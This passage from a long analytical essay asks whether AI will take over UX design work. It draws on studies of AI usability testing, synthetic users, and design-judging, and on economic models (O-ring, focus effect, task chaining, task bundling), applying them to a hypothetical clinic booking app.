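MeasuringU then ran a replication, which Nielsen cites in his scorecard, on a single test session. Two AI models each caught three of the four problems that a veteran researcher had found, and one model also raised six false alarms. Even if those four problems were a random sample of everything that goes wrong in usability tests, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 99%. They aren't a random sample, because they come from one person using one product. The session is enough to refute the claim that AI can't do the task at all, but it doesn't show how often a model would find real problems on the clinic's app.

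### AI models in place of users

Some companies go further and replace the participants with synthetic users, which are AI models that answer as a person would. In the simplest version, someone gives a general-purpose model a description, such as a retired teacher of 71 who rarely uses apps, shows it a screen and asks what that person would think. The model produces an answer that fits the description, based on its training data rather than on contact with a real person.

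A more elaborate method trains the model on real people's answers. *PerceptUI* (Bougie, Ye and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at a Toyota subsidiary, gave a model a screenshot, a description of a person, a question and the possible answers. For each training example, a stronger model saw which answer the real person had chosen and explained why it suited that person better than the others. The smaller model learned to produce both the explanation and the answer. Software then reviewed the smaller model's mistakes on a separate set of questions and rewrote that model's instructions to avoid them.

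One test used 300 pairs of designs from A/B tests, in which a company shows two versions of a page to different visitors and counts which one gets more of them to act. PerceptUI picked the winner 74% of the time and GPT-5 62%, where guessing gives 50%. GPT-5 mostly chose whichever design came second. It was right 90% of the time when the winner was in that position and 34% when it was not. A stricter score counts a pair only if the model is right in both orders. Guessing would get 25%, GPT-5 got 31% and PerceptUI 44%. (PerceptUI's figures don't quite fit together. A model that is right 62.1% of the time in one order and 86.4% in the other must be right in both at least 48.5% of the time.)

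PerceptUI also predicted how individual people would rate websites on a nine-point scale. It gave the exact rating 44% of the time, against 29% for GPT-5.5 and 24% for always choosing the most common rating. Knowing something about the person helped. Bougie and colleagues call this kind of performance human-level. That seems generous for a model that misses the exact rating more than half the time, though people's ratings of a website are partly noise, so nobody could predict them all.

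This method still needs real users to supply the answers the model learns from. PerceptUI also judges still pictures, so it doesn't go through the steps where users get stuck halfway through a form or press the wrong button and can't find their way back. Usability tests are designed to catch these problems. Bougie and colleagues themselves say that simulated responses should not replace human participation.

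Deng and colleagues tried to build "digital twins" of individual people. They gave a small Gemini model each participant's interview transcript and survey answers, and asked it to predict that person's reactions to the window company's adverts. The twins' predictions were off by about 1.03 points on a five-point scale, compared with 1.08 for a model given only basic facts such as age, home value and education. When people ranked three marketing claims, the twins put about two of the three pairs in the right order, compared with one and a half expected from guessing. Twins built from the richer AI interviews were no better than those built from the fixed questions.

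Twins did worse when their reasoning differed from the person's. Participants often reacted to an advert quickly and intuitively, especially to pictures and video, while the twins gave considered reasons. Twins were also less accurate when the advert raised something the interview hadn't covered. Showing them how the person had reacted to a similar advert made their predicted ratings more accurate. Differences in what the interviews covered may explain why earlier studies disagree. Deng and colleagues report that in one study of over 1,000 Americans, two-hour interviews clearly improved predictions, but the interviews covered many of the topics the researchers later tested. Across 19 other studies, extensive survey data did not give better predictions than basic demographics.

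Nielsen Norman Group, a UX research and training company, compared synthetic users with people and found that the synthetic users reproduced typical answers better than the variation in answers. It asked both groups what they would call the work of turning insights about people into product recommendations. About 70% of the 604 professionals and 84% of the 120 synthetic respondents gave an answer related to "UX". The platform that supplied the synthetic respondents sometimes reworded the question, which may explain part of the gap. Nielsen also says that synthetic users give feedback that is too nice.

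A simulated panel might be good enough to give the clinic a cheap first look at which of two reminder messages patients prefer. It is a poor way to find out who can't book at all, because its polite answers, clustered around the most common one, would not show that anyone was missing.

### Choosing what matters

Research produces more findings than anyone can act on, so someone has to choose which ones to use. Nielsen Norman Group's *Can AI Generate Good Designs from Raw User Data?* (2026) tested whether an AI model could make that choice. The model designed a form for rebooking a cancelled flight and a checkout for an online shop. It based half the designs on about 100 raw user comments, and the other half on findings and recommendations that a researcher had drawn from the same comments, using an AI tool but making the final choices. A person then scored the designs without knowing which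 input each was based on. Designs based on the raw comments met 69.5% of the criteria, and those based on the researcher's findings met 77.9%.

In the flight task, a few of the hundred comments complained about loyalty miles. None of the designs made from the raw comments told passengers what would happen to their miles, but every design made from the findings did. The model could design for the problem once someone had pointed it out, but it didn't pick the problem out of the comments itself.

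Part of the gap may not come from human judgement. The researcher's version added both a person's decisions and an extra stage of analysis, and the comparison can't separate their effects. A model that listed its own findings before designing might have noticed the loyalty miles. The scorecard also reflects someone's view that the miles belong on the form, which is the kind of judgement at issue.

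In October 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tried to automate its own work by giving six models eleven tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the two best models met 65% of the standard Epoch expects of employees. They did better on clearly defined work than on work that required judgement or picking up a pattern from examples. When given many examples of Epoch's style and asked for a graphic to match, Claude Fable 5.1 crammed a chart with information, while a human designer drew a simple, clear one. But Epoch had already dropped a basic chart-making task from the test, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try and Epoch now partly automates it.

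A second round in November included newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. On research tasks they struggled to pick out the key findings, and they preferred their own output to better human work.

If that preference holds in design, it is a serious weakness, because agents in Figma check their own screens and decide when to stop. There is some reason to think it does, since AI judges also overrated the agents' work on the Remote Labor Index. But Epoch's tasks are mostly research and writing, and the design evidence is more mixed. In FigmaEval, AI graders with a list of criteria usually preferred the same file as the professional designers did. In Nielsen Norman Group's flight and checkout study, an AI judge agreed with the human grader on about 96% of scoring decisions after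 calibration. A client can also use a different company's model as the judge and not tell it who made each design.

AI models therefore judge designs fairly well when somebody has written down what to look for. The clinic could give a model a scorecard that requires patients to be able to change an appointment outside working hours, and trust it to check whether a design meets that requirement. But whoever wrote the requirement has already done most of the work of choosing between designs.

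### Why designers use AI least with users

Nielsen Norman Group's *AI in UX* (2026) reports a survey of 521 UX practitioners, nearly all of whom had AI tools at work. They used AI most for desk work, such as background research and writing code, and least for work with users. While 65% used the AI features in their design tools, only 34% used those in research or analytics tools.

AI's limited ability explains some of this gap. A researcher who has seen a model invent events in a usability video has good reason to keep watching the videos. Limited ability explains less of the gap in interviewing, where GPT-5.1 matched professionals on content and better models have since come out.

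Output quality was the most common barrier to using AI, chosen by 54% of respondents, but that answer reflects both how good AI's output is and how much people trust it. A badly designed screen is easier to spot than a shallow interview, so a cautious researcher may avoid an AI interviewer even if it is good enough. This fits Nielsen's theory that AI takes over first where results are easy to check.

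Privacy and security were the next most common barrier, at 50%, and 59% of respondents could use only AI tools that their employer had approved. Recordings of users are more sensitive than most of what designers handle. Government bodies and nonprofits, which often have strict rules and small budgets, used AI agents about half as much as startups did. The survey covered barriers to AI in general, so it doesn't show how much privacy limits the use of AI for interviews.

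Habit probably plays a part too. AI features appear in design programs that people already use, whereas adopting an AI interviewer means choosing a new supplier, rewriting the consent form and persuading colleagues to trust the results. If habit is the main obstacle, use will rise as the tools become familiar, even if they don't improve.

Some teams may have a reason to interview users themselves even if AI can do it well. U-Site's *学びを外注してはならない* (2026), a Japanese translation of an article by Maria Rosala of Nielsen Norman Group, argues that human-led research would still be essential if AI's work were as good as a researcher's, because a team learns by watching users and can't outsource that learning. Nielsen Norman Group sells research training, but the point is fair. A developer who has watched a patient give up on a form will build the next form differently, and reading a summary may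 not have that effect. The argument also applies to research done by human colleagues, since a team that only reads their report has missed the sessions too. This is a reason for the decision-maker, who at the clinic could be the practice manager, to attend the sessions.

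## Why the tasks left to people can gain value

In tests so far, AI models draw a screen well once told what belongs on it, but they are less reliable at deciding what belongs there. Premise 3 is that such decisions, and the other tasks machines leave to people, are necessary to the product and gain value when machines do the rest. In one economic model, the tasks left to people do gain value, under conditions that design work only partly meets.

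### The O-ring model

Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, described production in which a mistake in any one of several tasks can spoil the product. The name comes from the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986, when it made no difference how well the other parts worked. Each task has a quality between 0 and 1, meaning the share of the product's value that survives the worker's mistakes, and the qualities multiply:

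value = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

Suppose each of the clinic's ten tasks reaches a quality of 0.95. The app keeps 0.95^10 of its possible value, or about 60%. If each task reaches 0.99, it keeps about 90%. A team that scores 0.04 higher on each task therefore makes an app worth about 50% more. Kremer used this effect to explain why pay rises steeply with skill and why highly skilled people work together. A careful researcher is worth more in a careful team, because colleagues waste less of the research.

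The same reasoning applies if one of the colleagues is a machine. David Autor made this argument in 2015, in a passage that *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022) quotes. Most work needs several inputs at once, he wrote, and "improvements in one do not obviate the need for the other". When machines make some steps cheaper or more reliable, the human steps become more valuable. If the prototype's quality rises from 0.8 to 1, any improvement in the interviews is worth 25% more.

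The quality of each design task probably does multiply the value of the others to some extent. In the Remote Labor Index, imagined clients accept or refuse a whole freelance project, which is close to Kremer's case. Nielsen Norman Group's flight and checkout designs suggest a weaker link, since the AI model's score fell by only about a tenth when it started from raw comments instead of a researcher's findings. The loss would be much larger for an app that solves the wrong problem, and very small for a good app with a slightly clumsy label.

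### The focus effect

Each worker in Kremer's model does one task. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) instead model a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among many tasks. When a machine takes over a task, the worker spends the freed time on the others and does them better. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans gives the example of a manager who spends less time on scheduling and has more attention for a difficult negotiation.

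*How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, an essay in the economist Alex Imas's newsletter, goes through the model step by step. A job has n tasks, the worker has h hours, and each hour on a task adds a units of quality. If the worker divides the time evenly, each task gets h/n hours and output is

Y = (a × h/n)^n

Now a machine takes over k of the tasks and does each at quality θ (theta). The worker has n − k tasks left and can give each of them h/(n − k) hours:

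Y = θ^k × (a × h/(n − k))^(n − k)

Output has risen if the second expression is larger than the first, which works out as

θ > (a × h/n) × ((n − k)/n)^((n − k)/k)

The first factor on the right is the quality the worker used to reach on every task. The other factor is below 1 as long as the worker keeps at least one task. So the machine can do its tasks worse than the worker did and still improve the product.

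Suppose the clinic's designer has ten hours for the ten tasks, and the quality of each task equals the hours spent on it. Each task gets one hour and reaches quality 1, so output, the product of the ten qualities, is 1. An agent then takes over five of the tasks and does them at quality 0.6, worse than the designer did. The designer now has two hours for each of the other five, which reach quality 2. Output rises to (0.6 × 2)^5, or about 2.49. The agent would have improved the app at any quality above 0.5.

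Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in May 2026 that if AI automates 90% of a job, everyone will do the other 10%. At the clinic, the agent would then do nine tasks and the designer would spend ten hours on the last one, which would reach quality 10. The agent's break-even quality rises to 0.1^(1/9), or about 0.77, because nine mediocre quality scores multiply to a very small number. With an agent of quality 0.6, output would be only 0.10. If the tool costs nothing, a clinic with that agent does best by handing over four tasks, which gives an output of 2.78.

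A better app does not by itself make the designer's time more valuable. When the designer did all ten tasks, 1% more of their time improved every task and raised output by about 10%. With five tasks automated, it raises output by about 5%. The app must therefore be twice as good as before for an extra minute of the designer's time to add as much as it used to, which requires an agent of quality 0.57. If the agent's quality is between 0.50 and 0.57, the clinic gets a better app, but an extra minute of design adds less than it did before. This is a gap in the usual version of premise 3, which treats a better product as proof that the remaining human work has gained value.

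### What an extra hour buys

The calculation assumes that ten hours of interviewing are ten times as good as one hour, but few design tasks work like that. Suppose quality grows with the square root of the hours, so that doubling the time improves a task by 41%. A designer who hands over five tasks then raises each of the other five to a quality of only 1.41. With the 0.6 agent, output now falls to 0.44, whereas before it rose to 2.49.

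| Tasks automated | Hours for each remaining task | Break-even agent quality if quality equals hours | Break-even agent quality if quality grows with the square root |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 0.39 | 0.62 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 9 | 10 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| 10 | None | 1 | 1 |

Some evidence suggests that the number of customer needs found grows more slowly than the square root of the number of interviews. In Deng and colleagues' AI interviews, nearly six times as many interviews found about twice as many needs, whereas square-root growth would have given 2.4 times as many. The larger total also included rewordings of the same need, so the returns probably fell even faster.

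The value of extra interviews depends on how common the problem is, though. If three patients in ten have a certain problem, five interviews have an 83% chance of finding someone with it and ten have a 97% chance, so the second five add little. If one patient in twenty has it, the chance rises from 23% to 40%, so the second five add almost as much as the first. A rare problem may also be serious, such as a form that doesn't work with a screen reader. A designer who spends the freed time on rare problems is therefore closer to the optimistic version of the model.

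Multiplying the task qualities also overstates how far excellent work on one task can make up for poor work on another. In the first example, five tasks at quality 2 more than offset five at 0.6. But a patient who can't find the "confirm" button gains nothing from how well the designer understood her, just as extra care with the rest of the shuttle would not have saved it.

Kremer's own version avoids this because quality cannot exceed 1, so extra time helps only workers who were making mistakes because they were rushed. Suppose a rushed designer reached a quality of 0.8 on each of ten tasks, but could do a task perfectly with two hours. Output was 0.8^10, or 0.11. If an agent takes over five tasks and also does them at 0.8, output triples to 0.33. A designer who already did all ten tasks perfectly would gain nothing from extra time, and an agent that did five of them at 0.6 would cut output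 from 1 to 0.08. In this version, the focus effect should be stronger for an overworked freelancer than for a large public service with a specialist for every task.

Designers also have to move their time to the tasks that need it. Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin disagree about how easy that is in *The classic model that shows why AI exposure could increase wages*, an episode of their economics podcast. Benzell compares it to basketball, where a tall player could not turn height into agility if height stopped mattering. Fradkin thinks this is a straw man, since Gans and Goldfarb are talking about time and not talent. Benzell has a point about designers, because someone an agency hired for drawing may be a poor interviewer, and two hours of poor interviewing might be worth less than one hour of good drawing.

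People may also choose to spend the time on something else. Gans describes a software engineer who uses AI for documentation and routine debugging, then spends the spare hours refining a tool because the work is enjoyable. A designer who loves typography could easily spend the time saved on type while the disagreement about the reason-for-visit form goes on.

Skills can fade as well. In *Workflows and Automation*, a working paper by the economist Philip Trammell, performing one task makes a worker better at related ones. Automating the first few of these related tasks then adds little or nothing to output, because workers keep doing some of them by hand to stay good at the rest. Fradkin's example is a podcast transcript, which is hard to edit well if you weren't in the conversation. Many designers would similarly say they sketch by hand because they notice missing steps in a flow while drawing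 it.

### Adoption in lumps, and what it means for exposure scores

The assignment rule considers one task at a time. Gans and Goldfarb show that this is incomplete when the qualities of the tasks multiply, because automating one task then changes the gain from automating another. For example, a tool that draws screens adds more if the interviews are good, and the interviews are better if another tool has already freed the designer's time.

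As a result, firms may automate several tasks at once even if the tools improve smoothly. Take the square-root version again, with invented prices. An app of quality 1 is worth $1,000 to the clinic, and its value rises in proportion to quality. Automating each task costs $700 for software, setup and an outside checker. With an agent of quality 0.95, the clinic would lose money however many tasks it automated, and its smallest loss would be $29, from automating four. At quality 0.96, automating one task still loses $158, but automating four gains $132. The clinic therefore goes from automating nothing to automating four tasks after a one-point improvement. Someone who checked only one of those tasks each year, and found each time that the tool was not worth buying, would have had no warning.

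Gans and Goldfarb's most hopeful result is that partial automation can raise labour income, because the machine's output multiplies the value of the bottleneck tasks, the ones that limit the quality of the whole product. The result depends on the worker's hours staying the same. A clinic that was happy with its old app could give five tasks to an agent of quality 1 and buy five hours of design instead of ten. Whether clients choose the better app or the smaller bill depends on demand, which premise 5 covers.

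Gans and Goldfarb also conclude that exposure scores overstate job loss when tasks are complements. The scores add up tasks as if they were separate, but in the model the designer who has handed over half the tasks still works ten hours and may produce a much better app. Imas's newsletter compares a management consultant with a truck driver. The consultant has a higher exposure score, but uses AI for data analysis and slides and spends more time with the client. The driver's job is mostly one task, so a machine that can drive could do nearly all of it.

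The criticism is fair, but it depends on a designer's hours staying fixed and on extra time being beneficial, and neither is guaranteed. An exposure score can be too low as well as too high, because machines sometimes take over tasks they do worse than people.

### Chains of tasks

A person who checks every piece of AI work may spend most of the saved time on checking. An agent can avoid this by doing several steps in a row, so that the person checks only the last one. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, call such a run an AI chain. If the AI has to succeed at every step and starts again whenever the check fails, the expected human time is

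time to check the last step / (chance of success at step 1 × chance at step 2 × …)

The figures below are from their example. The clinic's tasks are added to make it concrete, and the unit is hours.

| Step | Time by hand | Time to check one AI attempt | Chance that AI succeeds | Cheapest choice for this step alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyse the interviews | 25 | 25 | 95% | Person (25) |
| Define the problem | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | Person (6) |
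| Sketch the flow | 8 | 4 | 90% | AI (4.4) |

If the clinic picks the fastest option for each step separately, the three steps take 35.4 hours. If AI does all three and the designer checks only the sketch, they take 4/(0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9), or 15.6 hours. The clinic should therefore let AI define the problem, even though AI gets it wrong seven times out of ten and a person would do it in six hours. If a person defined the problem, the chain of AI steps would break, and somebody would have to spend 25 hours analysing the interviews or checking the AI's analysis.

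This is a serious difficulty for premise 3, because defining the problem is the task that designers most often expect to keep. The result, however, requires the designer to recognise a wrong definition by looking at the sketch. The sketch shows whether patients can change an appointment at midnight, but not whether that was why they missed appointments. To find that out, the designer would have to go back to the interviews. With these numbers, the chain stops being worthwhile once each check takes more than about nine hours, and rereading all the interviews would take 25 hours. A careful clinic would therefore have the designer define the problem, while a careless one would approve the sketch, saving 20 hours, and might discover the mistake months later or never.

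The order of the steps also affects how much AI a firm uses. Demirer and colleagues consider two steps that AI does fairly well and two that it does badly. If the good and bad steps alternate, the firm uses no AI, because each good step would need its own check. If the two good steps are next to each other, one check covers both, so the firm gives both to AI. At the clinic, sketching the flow, drawing the screens, writing the text and building the prototype come one after another, so they suit a chain of AI steps with a single check. Interviews come before them and patient tests after. A team that stopped to discuss every screen with the receptionists would break up the chain and probably use less AI.

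Some evidence suggests that firms already use AI this way. Demirer and colleagues combined the O\*NET task lists with exposure ratings and with Anthropic's data on the tasks AI already performs. O\*NET doesn't record the order of tasks, so they had a language model order them, and separately used business processes that practitioners had written down step by step. In both datasets, AI-run steps appeared side by side more often than expected by chance. Among similar steps, AI was more likely to do those in workflows where it also did the neighbouring steps. Among workflows with the same share of exposed steps, AI did fewer of those steps when they were scattered. Chaining would produce these patterns, but neighbouring steps may also share files and software, which would make it convenient to use AI for all of them.

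### When a machine can do the last task

The focus effect applies only while a person still has tasks to do. A reader commenting on the essay in Imas's newsletter pointed out that this implies office workers will be "more and more valuable" until they suddenly aren't.

The essay explains why employers might be quick to eliminate a job once few of its tasks are left. Suppose automating a task costs $10 million. If the worker has 19 other tasks, the firm still has to pay the salary, but if it is the only task left, the firm saves the whole salary. Firms therefore have the most reason to automate the last task of a job, and jobs that consist of only a few tasks. Someone who spends all day resizing banner ads is in a similar position to the truck driver, while a freelancer who does nine of the clinic's ten tasks is more like the consultant.

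Automating the other tasks can also make the last worker harder to replace, because a worker with one task left can spend all their time on it and do it very well. Suppose an agent can do any task at quality 1, and the designer spends all ten hours on the last one. Replacing the designer cuts output from 10 to 1 if quality equals hours, or from 3.2 to 1 if quality equals the square root of hours. At $1,000 per unit of quality, the clinic would lose about $2,200 in the square-root case to save $600 in pay, so it would keep the designer. But if quality can't exceed 1 on any task, the clinic saves the $600 and loses nothing. The more quickly extra hours stop helping, the smaller this focus effect is and the easier it is to replace the last person.

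Pay is hard to predict as full automation approaches. Gans notes that once it becomes credible, a worker's contribution may be growing while the employer's alternative to that worker is improving. A designer who asks the clinic for a raise would be worth more to it than ever, but the clinic would also be better able to refuse. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models very capable AI. In that model, pay always drops when a machine takes over a group's last task, if the task had been left to people because the technology wasn't ready and not because computing power was short. It drops because the workers had been earning extra as the only ones who could do something the economy needed.

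Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Expertise*, find a similar rise and fall in a model based on specialist knowledge. Automation raises experts' wages until it reaches the expert tasks. After that, anybody can do the job with the machine's help, many more people enter it, and pay falls. An occupation can shrink even while its wages rise. Proofreaders' relative wages rose by 15% between 1980 and 2018, but the number of proofreaders fell by 43% between 2000 and 2018. Those who remained may well have done the more valuable part of the work, which would fit premise 3.

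### Weak links in the whole economy

Some economists expect people to stay valuable for decades across the whole economy for the same reason. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call a task a weak link if a shortage of it holds back everything else. They assume the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below 1, as in the CES model with complementary tasks. In their simplest example, when every task except one is in unlimited supply, total output equals the output of that one task.

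Jones and Tonetti's history of the American economy since 1950 suggests that growth depends heavily on automating new tasks. If businesses had automated only the tasks that machines already did in 1950, 87% of productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened, even with the same improvement in the machines. In their projections, if AI continues the historical pattern, annual growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075, because slowly improving human work limits total output. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes around 2060, but only once machines have taken over the last weak links. The estimates are rough because they rely on ChatGPT's answers about which tasks firms had automated in each period, a step Jones and Tonetti call "heroic".

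Weak links could protect workers in general without protecting designers. If AI makes most things cheap, the scarce tasks might be nursing or laying pipes. Benzell and Fradkin think O-ring logic describes about 80% of what happens at the level of one worker but only 20 or 30% across the economy, because the economy has more ways around an obstacle. The seal mattered enormously when the shuttle was the only way to carry people into orbit from the United States, but there are now several kinds of rocket with different weak points. The clinic could likewise get around a badly designed app by buying a ready-made booking system or extending its phone hours.

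Restrepo's model is less favorable to designers. It assumes that computing power keeps growing without limit and that developers eventually build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as the ability to do all economically useful work with enough computing power. He divides work into two kinds, bottleneck and supplementary. The economy needs more bottleneck work, such as producing energy or advancing science, to keep growing. Supplementary work is valuable, but the economy can grow indefinitely with a fixed amount of it. He suggests that design may be supplementary, along with literature, hospitality and customer support.

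In the long run, machines take over all the bottleneck work, and people may keep some of the supplementary work. Designers might then keep designing forever because automating their work isn't worth the computing power. This is nearly the opposite of the reason in premise 3. Their pay could never exceed the cost of the computing that would replace them, because clients would otherwise switch to machines. Restrepo doesn't exempt tasks that need a "human touch". He argues that a machine could make up for the lack of it with more computing. For example, you might value a tireless AI team that knows you perfectly more than a human therapist.

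In the model, workers' share of total income falls towards zero, but their combined wages are at least as high as before AGI, because workers could always produce things together as they did before. This argument fails if people also need other scarce resources, such as land or energy, which they would have to compete with the AI economy to buy. It also applies only to workers' combined wages, so designers could lose while others gain.

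In both Restrepo's model and Jones and Tonetti's, human work is scarce and well rewarded while machines can't do it, and the reward shrinks once they can. The main difference is that Jones and Tonetti ask how long the weak links last, while Restrepo describes what happens after machines can do everything. In Jones and Tonetti's baseline, some weak links remain for at least fifty years. Restrepo gives no date for when machines can do everything.

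Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, adds that physical tasks may take much longer to automate than mental ones, because moving about in the real world takes far more computing than reasoning does. If some essential physical work can never be automated, workers keep a fixed share of income. In his numerical example, which uses very rough figures, machines can do the mental work after 11.5 years and the physical work only after 92. Few of the clinic's ten tasks are physical. Watching the reception desk and testing the prototype with patients in person give a designer some protection, but on-screen work gives none.

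## Who will do the tasks that remain

Premise 4 is that designers will do the tasks machines leave to people. No law reserves those tasks for designers, so employers decide who does them, mostly on cost and convenience. At the clinic, somebody has to watch the reception desk and notice that the phone rings while people are queuing, but that person need not be a designer. The receptionists are there every day, and the practice manager could spend a morning beside them.

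### Why employers bundle tasks

O\*NET records which tasks belong to an occupation but not why. *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) models how employers group tasks into jobs. A job's pay depends on the most expert task in it, so an employer who gives simple tasks to an expert pays expert rates for them. But if the employer splits the work, each person who receives it has to reconstruct what the previous person knew. In the model, employers set the boundaries between jobs by balancing the extra pay against this duplicated effort.

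Suppose an agency is designing the clinic's app. Ten hours of the work need a senior designer at $90 an hour, for tasks such as interviewing patients and defining the problem. The other 20 hours are production, which a junior at $40 an hour could do, but the junior would first spend eight hours catching up on what the senior learned. Then AI takes over all but two hours of the production. The figures are invented and leave out the AI fee.

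| | 20 hours of production | 2 hours of production |
|---|---|---|
| Senior does everything | $2,700 | $1,080 |
| Senior decides, junior produces | $2,020 | $1,300 |

Before AI, employing the junior saved the agency $680. With AI, it would cost an extra $220, because there is less production work but just as much catching up. The senior's paid hours rise from 10 to 12 and the junior's fall from 28 to zero. Gans reaches a similar result in the full model, where protecting a top job's bundle of tasks can preserve that job while eliminating the less expert role that used to do the automated task.

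AI can also change who does which tasks without automating any of them, by making work easier to hand over. If a searchable summary of the interviews let the junior catch up in one hour, splitting the work would cost $1,020, and the agency would want the junior back, though only for three hours.

Whether automation splits a job or widens it depends on the machine. If the machine has standard inputs and outputs, different people can do the work before and after it. If running it takes knowledge that only the person in the job has, that person takes on more tasks, at least in jobs below the top of the expertise range. Figma's agents fit both descriptions. They take a written brief and return an ordinary file, so in principle anybody could run one. But a brief seldom contains everything learned in user interviews, and the person who did them will notice sooner that a screen is wrong. Who does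 the remaining tasks therefore depends a good deal on how much of a project people can write down.

In the model, gradual improvements in technology noticeably shift the best division of tasks, but employers save very little by adjusting. Larger reorganisations come when the machine gets a standard interface or the number of separate jobs changes. An employer could therefore leave job descriptions alone for years and then redraw them all at once.

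Changing which tasks make up a job also changes which skills earn money. Gans gives the example of a radiologist whose hospital starts using AI to read images. The hospital could create a broad role that combines advising physicians with overseeing the AI, or give each task to a specialist. A minor skill in the old job may become central, and the skill that justified the old salary may stop mattering. Gans argues that studies of pay can even get the direction of AI's effect wrong if they assume jobs keep the same tasks.

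### Which tasks are the expert ones

In Autor and Thompson's account, who can do the remaining work depends on how much expertise it requires. They define expert tasks as problem-solving and decision-making that require specialised knowledge and training. If software takes over an accounting clerk's routine bookkeeping, what remains is mostly exceptions and conversations with clients. Fewer people qualify for that job, so pay can rise while employment falls, as happened to proofreaders. If software takes over the most demanding part of a job, more people can do the rest, so pay may fall while employment rises.

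Both patterns could apply to designers. For a UX designer who spends half the week with users, drawing screens is probably the simpler part of the job, and automating it leaves harder work that fewer people can do. For a designer who earns a living from polished layouts, drawing is the part that takes expertise. Once an agent can do it, the remaining tasks are talking to the client and choosing between versions, which many marketing managers already do.

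Premise 4 holds up better in the first case, but only for designers who are good at the remaining tasks. A visual designer who has never interviewed anyone, for example, has no particular advantage in competing for interviewing work.

### Product managers with an AI design tool

Figma has tested how far AI closes the gap in production skill. In *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?*, Stewart, Anise and colleagues (2026) recruited 50 product designers and 50 product managers and randomly gave half of each group Figma Make, a tool that turns written requests into working designs. Everyone had at least two years' experience and opened a Figma file at least once a month. Participants converted a social media app to dark mode, added a "Help and Support" option to a menu, and made a panel of comments open when someone clicked an icon.

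| | Designers | Product managers |
|---|---|---|
| Finished the comments panel, with or without AI | 90% | 56% |
| Effect of AI on the chance of finishing it | +2 points | +38 points |
| Time AI saved over all three tasks | 7.5 minutes (17%) | 23 minutes (35%) |

The time AI saved designers is barely distinguishable from chance, and in another version of the analysis it falls to three minutes. In that version, product managers without AI took about 26 minutes longer than designers without it, and AI saved the managers 22 minutes. A manager with AI was therefore only four or five minutes slower than a designer without it. The times cover only people who finished, and many more managers finished with AI than without it, so the two groups of managers are not quite comparable.

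All four researchers work for Figma, which wants product managers as customers. But they found little benefit for designers, Figma's main users, and a company trying to flatter its product would be unlikely to choose that result. Earlier trials in customer service and programming also found that AI helped less experienced people most.

The trial is good evidence that a product manager can do much of the clinic's drawing and prototyping once somebody has decided what to draw. In Autor and Thompson's terms, AI has made a scarce skill much less scarce. But the participants worked from a picture of the finished screen, so the trial didn't test whether a product manager could decide if the app needed a comments panel or what it should look like.

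### Two ways to staff the clinic's app

Suppose the clinic wants patients to be able to change an appointment at midnight, and an agent has produced both the screens and the working code. The clinic could hire a designer who also builds, or an engineer who also designs. Either can instruct the agent, but they differ in what they can check and in how much the faults they miss would cost. The designer earns $60 an hour and the engineer $80 (these figures are also invented).

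| Who checks the work | Hours | Pay | Expected cost of missed faults | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designer alone | 1 on screens, 4 on code | $300 | $300 (10% chance of a $3,000 code fault) | $600 |
| Engineer alone | 2 on screens, 1 on code | $240 | $200 (20% chance of a $1,000 design fault) | $440 |
| Both | 1 each on their own part, 1 each talking | $280 | None | $280 |

Keeping both specialists is cheapest until each spends more than about two hours explaining things to the other. Merging the jobs makes sense where communication is slow, as in a large company where people have to wait for every engineer, or where there is too little work for two people.

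If the clinic can have only one of them, the engineer is cheaper unless a missed design fault costs more than $1,800. A confusing staff page would cost much less, since the receptionists would complain and someone would fix it. A confusing "cancel" button that makes patients miss scans would cost more, so the clinic should want a designer for that page.

Better checking tools would change this calculation. If Nielsen is right that AI masters the most easily verified work first, software will take over much of the code checking before it can tell whether patients understand a page. The designer's four hours on code would then shrink faster than the engineer's two on screens, which favours the designer who builds. But design faults, unlike some code faults, usually don't crash the app. Patients who give up and phone instead may never appear in any report, so the clinic could easily believe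 that design faults do no harm.

The practice manager, who is in effect the clinic's product manager, already knows the patients and staff, so there is little to hand over. The clinic might only need to pay an engineer to check the work for an hour. However, a manager who designed the current booking system is poorly placed to hear what is wrong with it, and patients may be more polite to someone who runs their clinic. An outsider has an advantage in the interviews, but could be a researcher or even an AI interviewer rather than a designer.

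Nielsen expects two jobs to stay human, deciding what is worth doing and getting the team to agree. Both sound more like product management than design. Designers do both, but in most software companies the product manager is formally responsible for them.

### How far the jobs have merged

Surveys suggest that work is moving in both directions between designers and their colleagues. For *AI in Design 2026* (2026), the investment firm Designer Fund surveyed more than 900 designers. Of these, 65% said they were taking on more product or engineering work, and 40% said that product managers and engineers were contributing more to design. Designers won't always see the design work that others do, so the survey may understate that shift. In the survey McSaveney cites, a higher share of developers report doing design themselves.

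Half the designers surveyed in Designer Fund and Foundation Capital's *Craft* (2026) had put AI-generated code into a live product, although only a fifth called themselves design engineers. The share who had done so was 68% at early-stage companies and 33% at publicly traded ones. That fits the staffing example, because a start-up with three engineers has nobody spare to make a designer's small fixes. The survey question doesn't distinguish a designer who corrected a button's colour from one who built the booking system.

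Designers' jobs are mostly widening informally, without a new title or salary. In the Designer Fund survey, 73% of designers felt that expectations were rising, but only 28% of design leaders said their company had formally updated how it evaluates, pays or hires designers, and only 4% had changed pay structures. The share of designers who said AI had reduced collaboration rose from 5% to 20% in a year. This resembles what the bundling model would predict, since people who do more of the work themselves have less need to hand it over.

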